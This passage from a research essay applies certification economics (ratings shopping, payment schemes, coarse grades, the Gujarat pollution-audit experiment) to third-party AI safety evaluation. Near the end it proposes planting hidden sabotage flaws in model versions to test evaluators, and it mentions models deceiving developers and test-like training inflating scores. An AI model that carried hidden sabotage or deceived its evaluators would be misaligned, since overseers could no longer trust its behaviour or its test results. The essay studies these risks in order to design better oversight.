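| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 15.4 |

Issuers gain little from shopping for ratings when raters nearly agree, and Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain the timing of the ratings failures before the financial crisis. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, so they argue that conflicts of interest alone can't explain why an upward bias had appeared only recently. Their explanation is that assets had become more complex, which made ratings differ enough for shopping to be worthwhile. They quote Tom McGuire, a former chief of Moody's, who described the practice openly, saying that a bank that couldn't agree with the agency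 could adjust the numbers or try a competitor.

Readers could correct for shopping if they knew how many scores a seller had obtained. If they don't know, they either trust the published score too much or discount every score, which is unfair to a seller that took one test and published the result. Shopping by AI developers would do the most damage where evaluators disagree about methods, which seems more likely for tests of scheming than for tests of coding ability. Developers have few evaluators to choose from, but they could get a similar effect by running one evaluator's test under several settings and publishing the most flattering result.

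Skreta and Veldkamp find that the bias shrinks if investors commission the ratings instead, but they warn that the market for information could then collapse. A plausible reason is that each investor would rather wait for another to pay for a rating and then learn the result for free.

### What happens if readers pay

Stahl and Strausz give another reason to be careful about making readers pay, which applies even if the certifier is perfectly honest. They argue that a missing certificate is informative only if sellers commission the certificates. Buyers who pay for tests use them as spot checks.

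Their equations give the following results for a product worth 100 to a buyer if it is good and 20 if it is bad. A good product costs 50 to make, a bad one costs nothing, and three sellers in ten can make a good one. Buyers who couldn't tell good from bad would pay at most 44, which is less than a good product costs to make, so nobody would make one. If sellers pay for certification, the certifier charges 50. Every seller with a good product buys a certificate and charges 100, and every seller with a bad one sells it uncertified for 20, so buyers always know what they are getting.

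If the buyer pays for the test, the certifier's best fee is 20. Good sellers then charge 60, and about 43% of bad sellers bluff by also charging 60, so half of the products at that price are bad. The buyer tests two thirds of the products priced at 60 and buys the rest untested. The buyer can't gain by testing them all, because then no bad seller would bluff and the tests would be a waste of money. The certifier chooses a fee that makes good and bad products equally likely at that price, because buyers value a test most when they are most uncertain. It earns only 8 per seller, compared with 15 when sellers pay, so it would prefer to be paid by sellers.

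The result depends on sellers knowing their own quality, buyers noticing when a seller has no certificate, and a profit-seeking certifier always telling the truth. Stahl and Strausz deliberately leave capture out. They argue that a bad seller would like to bribe the certifier no matter who pays the fee, and that switching to investor-paid ratings makes sense only if capture is significantly worse when issuers pay. It may well be significantly worse, because a seller that pays the fee can also threaten to switch to another certifier.

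They make an exception for buyers' tests that are subsidised to cost less than they would commercially. These can be better for society than tests that sellers pay for, because occasional checks can be enough to discourage bluffing, which means fewer tests are needed. Their examples are consumer organisations such as Germany's Stiftung Warentest. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models at public expense, is in a similar position. Stiftung Warentest used to ask manufacturers for the products it tested, but switched to buying them in shops after it found that manufacturers had tampered with them. An evaluator that tests a model before release, however, has to accept the version the developer provides.

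### Paying AI auditors to be careful

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They model a proposal for regulatory markets, in which AI companies must buy oversight from private regulators licensed by the government. These regulators can invest in good methods or do almost nothing, and AI companies see which kind they face before deciding whether to develop their systems safely. The government can't observe a regulator's quality directly, so paying every regulator the same amount gives none of them a reason to invest.

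The government could pay a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches. Or it could pay every auditor but take the money back if the auditor misses unsafe behaviour it should have caught. Bova and colleagues call this second scheme a vigilant incentive. The table shows an auditor's average profit in their main example, where good methods cost 1, the payment is 1.2, and a careful auditor catches 60% of unsafe companies while a careless one catches none.

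| How AI companies behave | Careful auditor, bounty | Careless auditor, bounty | Careful auditor, vigilant | Careless auditor, vigilant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most because it covers the cases in which good auditing changes what companies do. In these cases, a careful auditor finds nothing wrong because its presence has made the companies behave. It therefore never earns a bounty and eventually stops investing in good methods. Under the vigilant scheme, a careful auditor keeps its payment and a careless one loses it. The payment only has to be slightly larger than the cost of good methods. The government needs its own way to discover what auditors missed, so the scheme can't replace public expertise.

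Bova and colleagues find that a government regulator that always audits carefully would deter more unsafe behaviour than the private market, but would also slow companies down where the risks are small. Private auditors stop investing when they can't change companies' behaviour, which limits this overregulation. The case for private auditors over a government regulator is weaker if accidents do a lot of harm to people outside the company, as they plausibly would with frontier AI.

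The model also leaves out much of what worries economists who study ratings. It matches each company with an auditor, so companies can't shop for a lenient one. Bova and colleagues expect AI companies to pay more to auditors they think will judge them favourably, and treat this as one reason careful auditing might lose money. They leave collusion and capture for later work. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), which uses a later version of the model, found that reducing the number of auditors from 50 to about 10 made no difference, but that reducing the number of AI companies to about 10 weakened the benefits, and there are even fewer companies at the frontier. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting developers choose their auditors and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead.

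Bova and colleagues' argument against bounties also applies to evaluators that no government pays. They warn that a reputation system can act as a bounty if auditors win trust and future work by reporting unsafe behaviour. An AI evaluator whose donations or press coverage depended on alarming findings would be in this position. It would have a reason to exaggerate problems and would get little credit when its scrutiny led a developer to behave well.

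### Why competition can help or hurt

Lizzeri finds that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything, while both Strausz and Bolton et al. find that it can make them less honest. These results are compatible because Lizzeri assumes that certifiers can commit to a disclosure rule and that buyers can see whether a seller used a certifier.

Adding a competing evaluator can improve the evidence about a model if all scores are public, but can make it misleading if the developer can hide scores. Suppose two evaluators each give a model a score with no bias and a standard deviation of 10 points. If both scores are public, a reader can average them, which reduces the standard deviation to about 7 points and adds no bias. If the developer instead publishes only the higher score and nobody knows the other exists, the published score is 5.6 points too high on average, even though both evaluators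 did the same work.

The effect of competition among certifiers depends on commitment as well as visibility. When certifiers can bend their reports, competition leaves each with less business to lose and makes a client's threat to leave more credible. When they can't, competition may produce different standards without misleading anyone. *Competition in Certification Markets* (Fazeli, 2019) models two certifiers that commit to public pass marks. One sets a high mark and the other the lowest possible, which lets them avoid a price war. Better sellers go to the strict certifier and weaker ones to the lenient one, so buyers can tell from the certificate which kind of seller they face. People who didn't know the pass marks could easily treat the two certificates as equivalent.

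Having more AI evaluators is beneficial if developers must disclose every test they commission and evaluators control their own reports. If developers can commission tests confidentially and choose which to publish, more evaluators will probably make the published evidence less reliable. A public register that records each test before anyone knows the result would remove most of the advantage of shopping for favorable results, but it would not stop an evaluator from softening its report to keep a client.

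### What to expect from fees, grants and public money

Economic models of certifiers predict that evaluators will report most favourably when the developer owes the fee only if it likes or publishes the result. Paying the fee in advance should reduce that bias, but developers will still publish selectively unless the contract requires disclosure or lets the evaluator publish independently. If evaluators with contingent fees were just as critical as those paid in advance, that would suggest reputation or professional values matter more than these models assume.

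In theory, an evaluator that depends heavily on one developer will be more lenient towards that developer than towards others. Free use of models and early access count as income here, so this also applies to evaluators that take no money from developers. The theory predicts the most leniency on questions that outsiders can't check later, so a good record on public models doesn't show that an evaluator would be equally frank about internal ones.

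Grants remove the pressure to please a paying client, but donors can create another pressure if they reward evaluators for finding problems. Public money does the most good when it pays for careful work regardless of the result and the government penalises evaluators for problems they miss. Few funders are likely to do that, because it requires someone who can tell whether an evaluator found no problems because there were none or because the testing was careless.

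## Theory: when a pass/fail grade informs more than a detailed report

In Lizzeri's model, a certifier withholds detail because that earns it more money. But many nonprofit certifiers also report little more than a pass. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, note that nonprofits controlled 209 of the 363 environmental labelling schemes in one index, and that such labels typically don't show how well a product did. They attribute this to testing being voluntary. A mediocre seller won't go to the trouble of proving that it is mediocre, but it may apply for a certificate that better sellers also hold. Readers then learn less about each tested product but something about many more products.

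### A worked example

Suppose again that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that each seller knows its own. The certifier measures quality perfectly and charges nothing, but taking part takes time and trouble that the seller values at c. A seller's income equals readers' estimate of its quality. The certifier tries to minimise the mean squared error of these estimates, which is the squared gap between estimated and true quality, averaged over all products. Without certification, readers would estimate every product's quality at 0.5, and the error would be 1/12, or about 0.083.

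If the certifier reports exact quality, the cost c deters weak sellers just as the fee did in Lizzeri's full-disclosure example, so only sellers with quality above 2c take the test. Readers make no mistakes about tested products, so the whole error, (2c)³/12, comes from untested ones. At a cost of 0.2, the top 60% of sellers take the test and the error is 0.0053.

If the certifier instead awards only a pass, with the mark at 0.5, readers value a passing product at 0.75 and any other at 0.25. A pass is therefore worth 0.5 to every seller that qualifies, so the better half of sellers apply and the error is 0.0208 as long as c is no more than 0.5. This error is larger than under exact reporting when tests are cheap, but smaller once c exceeds about 0.315.

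A mixed scheme does better than either. If the test costs 0.2, the certifier could report exact quality from 0.4 upwards, give a plain pass between 0.2 and 0.4, and certify nothing below 0.2. Readers value a plain pass at 0.3 and an uncertified product at 0.1, so a pass adds 0.2, which just covers the cost of the test. Now 80% of sellers take part, and the error falls from 0.0053 to 0.0013. Harbaugh and Rasmusen call this an honors scheme, because schools single out their best students and leave most of the others unranked.

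| Cost to seller | Exact: share tested | Exact: error | Pass mark at 0.5: error | Honors: share tested | Honors: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.0007 | 0.0208 | 90% | 0.0002 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.0053 | 0.0208 | 80% | 0.0013 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.0180 | 0.0208 | 70% | 0.0045 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.0427 | 0.0208 | 60% | 0.0107 |

Under the honors scheme in this example, readers still get exact results for every product that would have had one without it, and they can also divide the remaining products into two groups.

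### When a bare pass mark is best

Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that exact reporting is never the most informative scheme if taking part costs sellers anything. Adding a narrow pass grade just below the lowest exact result loses little detail, because the products in it are nearly alike. It also moves those products out of the untested group, where readers badly underestimated them. They also prove that the most informative scheme is always either pass/fail or honors. As the cost of testing falls towards zero, it is an honors scheme that reports almost every product exactly. These results therefore support some coarseness in general, but a bare pass mark only in particular cases.

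One such case is a market where most products are poor and excellent ones are rare. If the number of products falls steadily to zero as quality rises from 0 to 1, and testing costs 0.5, exact reporting attracts only 3.5% of sellers and leaves an error of 0.045. A pass mark at two thirds attracts 11% and leaves an error of 0.031. Adding an honors grade would make things worse. Taking the best products out of the pass group makes a plain pass less valuable, so the certifier would have to raise the pass mark to persuade any sellers to seek one.

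If most products are good and bad ones are rare, exact reporting may attract no sellers. Suppose the number of products rises steadily with quality, so that the average quality is two thirds. A perfect seller can gain at most one third by proving its quality, so it won't pay 0.5 for a report. But with a pass mark at one third, eight sellers in nine qualify, and buyers assume that any seller without a certificate is very bad. A pass is then worth 0.5, enough to cover the cost. This case is probably the closest to frontier AI if most leading developers are fairly careful and the main worry is the occasional exception. The result also depends on readers expecting good developers to take part.

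Here c is the cost of the test divided by the value of a good reputation, so it doesn't depend on how rich the developer is. If being thought the safest developer rather than the least safe is worth $50 million, and a test uses up $5 million in staff time and delay, c is 0.1. With evenly spread quality, exact results are then much more informative than a pass mark at 0.5. If readers care less about safety and the same reputation is worth only $12.5 million, c is 0.4 and the pass mark is better. Coarse grades are therefore most useful where the market rewards safety least.

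Several grades can be better than one when readers already expect different things of different sellers. Harbaugh and Rasmusen give the example of LEED, which rates the environmental performance of buildings at four levels, from Certified to Platinum. A Silver rating may be worth seeking for a firm with a poor reputation but not for one that everybody expected to do better.

### Voluntary and compulsory labels

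If coarse grades exist to attract volunteers, compulsory labels should be more detailed. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found this pattern in environmental labels from OECD countries. Of the 174 voluntary labels for which they found grading data, only five gave exact results or more than a few levels, while all five compulsory labels did so. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows that an appliance meets a standard for energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected running cost. Review websites such as CNET, which don't need the manufacturer's permission, also tend to publish numerical scores.

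Five compulsory labels are a small sample, and governments may require labels mainly where the details matter. But there is some evidence against the rival explanation that readers can't cope with detail. A 2005 law required the US Federal Trade Commission to consider replacing the figures on EnergyGuide labels with stars. After its own tests, the commission concluded that consumers learned most from exact information about expected costs.

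AI may be harder to understand than a refrigerator's electricity bill. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models a market in which only some users can interpret a truthful certificate. A developer may then earn too little from a more reliable AI model to justify building it, even if users as a whole would be better off with one. In the paper's model, standardised certification helps by increasing the share of users who can reward quality. This doesn't show that the standard should be a single grade, since a well-chosen number can be just as easy to understand.

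### Grades as a reason to improve

So far we have assumed that quality is fixed. But a certifier might want sellers to improve, and a pass mark can be a good way to motivate them because a seller who falls slightly short gets no credit.

In the earlier example, a product of quality q costs q²/2t to make, where t is the seller's efficiency. Suppose now that testing is free and that efficiency is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. With exact reports, each seller chooses q = t, and average quality is 0.75. With a pass mark at 1, a seller that misses the mark has no reason to make anything better than 0, and earns nothing. Even the least efficient seller breaks even by reaching the mark, so every product has a quality of 1. The extra quality costs sellers more than it is worth to buyers, so the pass mark is an improvement only if quality also protects other people, as safety does.

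The same pass mark does less good if some sellers are much weaker. When efficiency ranges from 0 to 1, half the sellers make products of quality 1 and the other half give up. Average quality is then 0.5, the same as under full reporting.

Economists have found more general conditions under which pass marks work well. Zapechelnyuk (2020), in *Optimal quality certification*, shows that simple rules, including pass/fail, are optimal for encouraging quality under standard assumptions. Augias and Perez-Richet (2023), in *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms*, reach a similar conclusion about choosing which applicants should receive a resource. They find that pass/fail is best overall, even though it gives applicants no reason to improve beyond the pass mark and selecting partly at random would encourage more improvement at the top. Their result seems most relevant to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether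 a developer may release a model.

Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010), in *Grading Exams*, find that coarse grades can also motivate students who care about their rank better than exact scores do. Suppose a strong student would score 80 without working and 90 with work, and a weak one would score 60 or 70. If the teacher publishes exact scores, the strong student comes first even without working. If 85 earns an A and everything from 60 to 84 earns a B, the strong student has to work to rank above the weak one. In their model, the best scheme gives out fewer A's than there are top students. An AI developer that mainly wants to look safer than its competitors might respond to coarse grades in the same way.

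When test results depend partly on luck, as real ones do, the best grading scheme depends on how effort changes the results. In *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard*, Saeedi and Shourideh (2020) assume that every seller must take the test and that the certifier sees a noisy result. If effort makes better results more likely across the whole range, full disclosure motivates sellers most, because merging grades weakens the reward for doing better. If effort makes results more variable, as in risky research, the certifier should merge the bad results so that sellers don't fear them. If effort makes results more consistent, as in maintenance, the certifier should merge the good results and report the bad ones exactly.

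Much safety work probably resembles maintenance, since it mostly prevents rare, severe failures. An outstanding score may then reflect luck more than care, while a terrible score is strong evidence of carelessness. So an evaluator that wanted to encourage careful work would describe failures in detail and give all good results the same grade. This is nearly the opposite of an honors scheme, which gives details only about the best products. The schemes differ because sellers in Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model can decline to be certified, and a promise to describe failures in detail would discourage them from seeking certification.

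Sellers may also raise their scores without improving their products, which Saeedi and Shourideh call window dressing. Training a model on material that resembles the test would be an example. Saeedi and Shourideh identify conditions under which the certifier should merge results at one end of the scale into a single grade, even when higher scores would otherwise be good evidence of effort. Which end to merge depends on where scores reflect real work more than window dressing. If developers reach the highest scores mainly by preparing for the test, small differences among those scores aren't worth publishing.

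### Keeping failures secret

Many certifiers announce successes and say nothing about failures. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole argue in *Fear of Rejection?* (2013) that this happens because sellers choose their certifier, and no seller wants its rejection made public. Bond issuers, for example, could pay a rating agency a "break-up fee" for a rating that the agency never published. Certifiers that charged nothing and only wanted more sellers to use them would also keep rejections secret. A grant-funded evaluator that needs developers to volunteer would face the same pressure.

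In their model, publishing rejections can hurt readers. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 100 or 40, and the seller doesn't yet know which. A strict certifier approves only products worth 100, while a lenient one approves both kinds. A seller that the strict certifier rejects can go to the lenient one, but the delay costs it 10% of its income.

When rejections are secret, sellers try the strict certifier first. If they all went straight to the lenient one, its certificate would be worth 70, but a seller could expect 81.5 by trying the strict certifier first. Since every seller does this, readers infer that any product with a lenient certificate has failed the strict test, and pay 40 for it. Sellers end up with 68 on average. If the law requires certifiers to publish rejections, a seller that tries the strict certifier can still expect only 68, while one that goes straight to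 the lenient certifier can get 70. All sellers therefore choose the lenient certifier, and readers can no longer tell the two kinds of product apart.

This warning is useful, but it depends on demanding conditions. Farhi and colleagues assume that readers understand what a lenient certificate implies, and they accept that the case for publishing rejections is stronger if readers are naive. In their model, tests make no random errors, so a seller can't get a better result by trying another equally strict certifier. AI tests do make such errors, and few readers know which evaluators are strict. Publishing failures therefore still seems the safer policy for AI.

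In the model, sellers are more likely to want detailed grades if detailed grading is cheap, if a second application would delay them too much, or if some buyers pay extra for proven quality. Farhi and colleagues suggest that bond ratings became useful in this way in the mid-1970s, when regulators began using them to judge whether financial firms were solvent, which created strong demand for the safest bonds. A seller that only needs people to adopt its product prefers a simple pass. By the same logic, a developer competing for cautious customers would want a detailed grade, while one that only needs permission to release an AI model wouldn't.

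### Bribes and dangerous detail

The argument that vague certificates discourage bribery also works when the vagueness is random. Suppose that half of all products are worth 1, the others are worth 0, and the certifier gives its top grade to only half of the good ones. All other products get the lower grade and are worth a third on average. A false top grade then raises the price of a bad product by two thirds, instead of by 1 as it would if the certifier reported everything. Pollrich and Wagner find that a certifier that cares enough about its future income can stay honest while reporting everything, but one that cares somewhat less can stay honest only by adding noise. Banning vague certificates could then destroy the market, especially where certifiers earn little.

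This is a weak argument for vague safety reports. Giving good and bad models the same grade sacrifices a lot of information for the sake of honesty, and changing how evaluators earn their income would be a more direct solution. But the argument does suggest that a regulator who demands detailed reports should also check whether evaluators have reasons to falsify them.

Detail may also be harmful in itself. Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, study a regulator that knows which banks are weak. Publishing that information can stop banks from sharing risks with each other, much as health insurance would be hard to arrange if everyone knew who would fall ill.

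A simple example shows why the right amount of detail can vary. Ten banks each need 1 unit of money to survive. Nine will have 1.2 and one will have nothing. If nobody knows which bank is the weak one, they can agree to share, and each ends up with 1.08. If the regulator names the weak bank beforehand, the others won't share with it and it fails. But if three banks will have nothing and seven will have 1.2, sharing among all ten leaves each with only 0.84, and they all fail. Naming all three weak banks saves seven. Naming only two saves eight, because the remaining eight can still share and have 1.05 each. In an earlier version of the paper, Goldstein and Leitner similarly concluded that no disclosure is best in normal times and partial disclosure is best in bad times.

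For AI, the harm from detail is more direct, because a full report on a dangerous model could help an attacker. This is a good reason to keep the public report coarse even when testing is compulsory. But it justifies withholding only the dangerous details, and perhaps only until the developer has fixed the problem. It does not justify withholding the number of tests, the overall failure rate or how much access the evaluator had to the model. The evaluator could also still give a government the full report.

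### What a grade costs readers

Mean squared error ignores differences in what readers need to know. In the worked example with a cost of 0.35, a pass mark at 0.5 leaves a smaller error than exact reports, 0.021 against 0.029. The pass mark is all a government needs if it wants to know only whether quality exceeds 0.5. It is much less informative for a hospital that requires at least 0.8, because 60% of the products that pass fall below that level. Exact reports would have told the hospital everything it needed, since every seller above 0.7 would have taken part. A single pass mark therefore works well only if most readers would set it at about the same level.

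An honors scheme would suit this hospital too. Another possible compromise is to let some readers see the full report, but this may reduce participation. A mediocre developer that would volunteer if it expected a plain pass may stay away if its most important customers will see the exact result.

Pass marks also lead sellers to aim for the threshold. In the example about making sellers improve, every seller stopped at exactly 1. *Designing quality certificates*, by Hui, Jin and Liu, studies a change at eBay, which replaced most of the customer reports in the criteria for its seller certificate with administrative data. Sellers found the new criteria easier to control, put more effort into what those criteria covered, and aimed more precisely at the threshold. Buyers valued the certificate more after the change. But where a criterion is only a rough measure of safety, a developer that aims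 precisely at the pass mark may meet it without being much safer.

A grade can also conceal a poor test. Suppose every product takes a test with a pass mark of 0.5, and the test misgrades one product in five. A passing product is then worth 0.65 on average instead of 0.75, and the readers' error nearly triples, from 0.021 to 0.061, even if they know how unreliable the test is. Readers who see only the grade probably won't know that, but someone with the full report could at least notice that the evaluator ran few tests or used a weakened version of the model.

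The pass mark may also be too low if sellers choose the test themselves. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that simple pass/fail tests are then likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could give buyers better information and spend less on testing by raising the mark.

### Judging a coarse grade

Whether a coarse grade is justified depends first on whether the developer could have refused the test. If it could, and testing is costly relative to the value of a good reputation, a coarse grade may bring in developers that would otherwise reveal nothing. If testing is compulsory, that benefit disappears, and the evaluator needs another reason to withhold detailed results, such as the danger of publishing them or the aim of pushing developers up to a standard. Readers should then ask whether the pass mark is close to the level of safety they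 need. If different readers need different levels, they should get a more detailed report.

These economic models make predictions about AI evaluation that public records can test. Evaluators that need a developer's cooperation should publish coarser results than those that test released models without asking permission. Grades should become finer when governments make testing compulsory, except where publishing the detail is dangerous. In voluntary schemes, exact results should come mainly from the strongest developers, while middling ones advertise only that they passed. Developers' scores should also cluster just above any threshold that affects their sales or freedom to release a model.

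The most direct test of whether Harbaugh and Rasmusen's explanation applies to AI would be an evaluator switching from detailed scores to grades. If the explanation applies, developers that had stayed away, especially those with mediocre models, should start to take part. If only the same developers take part, readers lose detail and learn nothing about other developers.

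## Experiments on how auditors are chosen and paid

In theory, an auditor will be lenient if the company it assesses chooses it, pays it and can replace it. This is hard to test in existing markets because companies with something to hide may look for lenient auditors, so the effect of the payment is hard to separate from differences between companies. An experiment can avoid this problem by deciding at random which companies choose their own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this with working auditors and their clients in Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

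### Pollution audits in Gujarat

From 1996, Gujarat required plants that were likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, a firm that was supposed to take air and water samples on three visits a year and report to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore can't have been taking all the samples they reported.

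The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old system. They assigned each treatment plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. At that rate, an auditor that invented its readings on ten visits had an 89% chance of having at least one of those visits checked.

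In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. This pay scheme avoids the flaw that Bova and colleagues found in bounties, because a careful auditor still earned the bonus when a plant had cleaned up because of its presence.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured some control plants without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of control plants were within the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, and that 73% were between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

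| Measure | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Particulates just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates just under the limit, according to re-measurement | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still put too many treatment plants just under the limit for particulates.

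The re-measurements showed that plants' actual emissions were widely scattered, so the cluster of reported readings just below the limit did not reflect real emissions. Auditors had even reported some very clean plants as narrowly compliant, perhaps because inventing an unremarkable number was cheaper than measuring properly. Without the re-measurements, plants spending just enough to comply could have explained the cluster. Similarly, if AI models' scores clustered just past a safety threshold, no one could tell from the scores alone whether developers had aimed for the threshold or evaluators had helped the models pass.

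The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treatment plants than at control plants. Most of the difference was in water pollution. Extreme readings at a few control plants account for part of the difference, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and many of them remained over the limit. The regulator's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants improved most. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in less than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution below 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore seem to have changed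 behaviour mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the changes as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately. Some might achieve little alone. A central pool doesn't stop a plant that still chooses its own auditor from shopping for a lenient one. Random assignment removes that choice, but an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling will still be tempted to invent readings. A common fund for AI evaluators would copy only one part of the package, and the experiment doesn't show that this part would work without the others.

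Several audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported readings as compliant 18 percentage points less often at treatment plants than at control plants. So the improvement didn't come simply from better firms joining the treatment group.

Higher pay can't easily explain it either. The average fee rose by 21,000 rupees, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor that had been inventing readings would have to spend about 26,000 more to do the work properly. An auditor that cared only about that year's profit would have earned more if it took the higher fee and kept inventing readings. The accuracy bonus was too small to change this on average, because the most accurate auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more per audit than the least accurate. Auditors probably also feared losing future work or their licence, although the researchers had announced no such penalty.

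The second year provides some evidence about paying auditors for accuracy. In the first year, before the accuracy bonus began, treatment auditors already reported more pollution than control auditors, so random assignment, the central pool and re-measurement together had an effect without it. When the bonus began, reported pollution at treatment plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to control plants. It had been falling until then, apparently because the plants were getting cleaner.

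But the researchers didn't randomise the bonus, and other changes at the same time might have contributed to the jump. They showed auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings and sent the regulator a summary of auditors' accuracy. The number of audit firms working on treatment plants also rose from 18 to 27. Re-measurement may also have had its own effect. Once the colleges began to re-measure control plants, auditors who had recently had a plant checked reported more accurately at control plants, even though those plants still chose and paid them. The researchers treat this evidence as tentative.

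### Laboratory markets for audits

Laboratory experiments can change who hires the auditor without changing the rest of the market. *The Impact of Consulting Services on Audit Quality* (Kowaleski, 2018) describes the usual set-up, in which some participants play managers who produce assets and sell them to buyers. The managers hire other participants as auditors to verify the managers' reports of the assets' value.

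Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, used a market of this kind to compare rules about who hires and fires the auditor. They could observe breaches of independence directly, which is rarely possible in real audits. When investors rather than managers could hire and fire the auditor, the proportion of breaches fell significantly. Further analysis suggests that the fall in breaches also increased the total gains from trade.

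Real investors may each leave the choice of auditor to the others, as they might with paying for ratings, but a third party could choose for them. Hurley, Mayhew and Obermire tested this in *Realigning Auditors' Accountability* (2019), telling auditors explicitly that they were working on the investors' behalf. Audit quality rose significantly, even though the third party chose auditors at random. It rose further when the third party took auditors' past accuracy into account.

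The first result combines two changes, because auditors had a new employer and were also reminded whom they served. The second isolates the value of rewarding accuracy better than the Gujarat experiment could. The reward was also future work instead of a cash bonus, and that kind of reward might suit AI evaluators that don't charge fees.

*Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* reports similar evidence from an experiment with 81 professional auditors in eastern China, which varied whether a regulator appointed the auditor and how high the risk of litigation was. Appointment by the regulator improved independence, but the participants were answering a survey and had no real client to lose.

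Formally changing who hires the auditor may also achieve less in practice than in laboratory experiments. American law gives the task to a committee of the company's board, but the working paper *Auditor Hiring Control* presents evidence that managers remain involved. An AI developer could likewise keep much of its influence over an evaluator someone else appointed, because it would still control access to the model.

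Kowaleski's experiment tested whether selling consulting services makes auditors more lenient. The planned analysis found no difference in average audit quality, but quality varied more when auditors also did consulting. An unplanned analysis suggests that these auditors cooperated more with managers, which raised quality when managers wanted a good audit and lowered it when they didn't. If that holds for AI, an evaluator that sells safety advice might serve a careful developer well but be a bad choice for a careless one.

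### A simulated market for AI evaluations

Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with AI evaluators. The nearest substitute is a simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026). It covers 40 months in a market with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Language models make strategic decisions for organisations such as developers and funders in one version, while the organisations follow fixed rules in the other. Even the standard set-up includes something like ratings shopping, because only each developer's best score so far is published.

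In one comparison, Dave and colleagues gave the evaluator a conflict of interest and examined whether a few developers ended up with more of the market. The two versions of the simulation showed differences in opposite directions. The version with language models had only two runs. The rule-based version gave a p-value of about 0.20, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. They conclude that the evidence is too weak to establish an effect.

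Two runs are too few. Removing other parts of the market, such as the regulator or the media outlet, had effects on concentration that were small or changed direction, sometimes between repeated runs with the same starting settings.

A simulation with language-model actors generates hypotheses, as Dave and colleagues acknowledge, and it is not a trial. A language model playing a developer draws on what people have written about companies, so it may reproduce familiar stories about conflicts of interest even if real developers would behave differently. The researchers also chose the market's rules, which partly determine the results. More runs would make the simulation's results more precise, but they wouldn't show whether a real evaluator softens its reports to please a client.

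### What an experiment with AI evaluators would need

The Gujarat reform relied on a cheap second measurement that everyone could accept as close to the truth. Some AI evaluations meet this condition even better than pollution readings do. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, but a developer can preserve an exact copy of a model, so a second evaluator can repeat a test of its coding ability or of how often it refuses dangerous requests.

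Judgments about a model's dispositions are much harder to check. No test fully reproduces the situations in which a model would have the chance to deceive its developers, and two careful evaluators could disagree about the same model. Paying evaluators to agree with a second opinion could then make reports worse. An evaluator that found faint signs of deception, and expected other evaluators to miss them, would earn more by leaving them out of its report.

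Researchers could get round this by using models whose flaws they already know. They could train several versions of a model, plant a hidden flaw in some of them, such as a tendency to sabotage code in rare circumstances, and see which evaluators report it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Rahman for a similar contract, in which the employer makes random changes and checks whether the monitor reports them. An evaluator might miss a planted flaw through lack of skill rather than leniency, so each evaluator should work under both payment arrangements, as some of the Gujarat auditors did. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones.

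The small number of developers is a harder problem to solve. If researchers randomly assigned two of the five leading developers to a new payment arrangement, there would be only ten ways to choose the pair. Even the clearest possible result, with those two receiving the two harshest reports, would occur by chance one time in ten.

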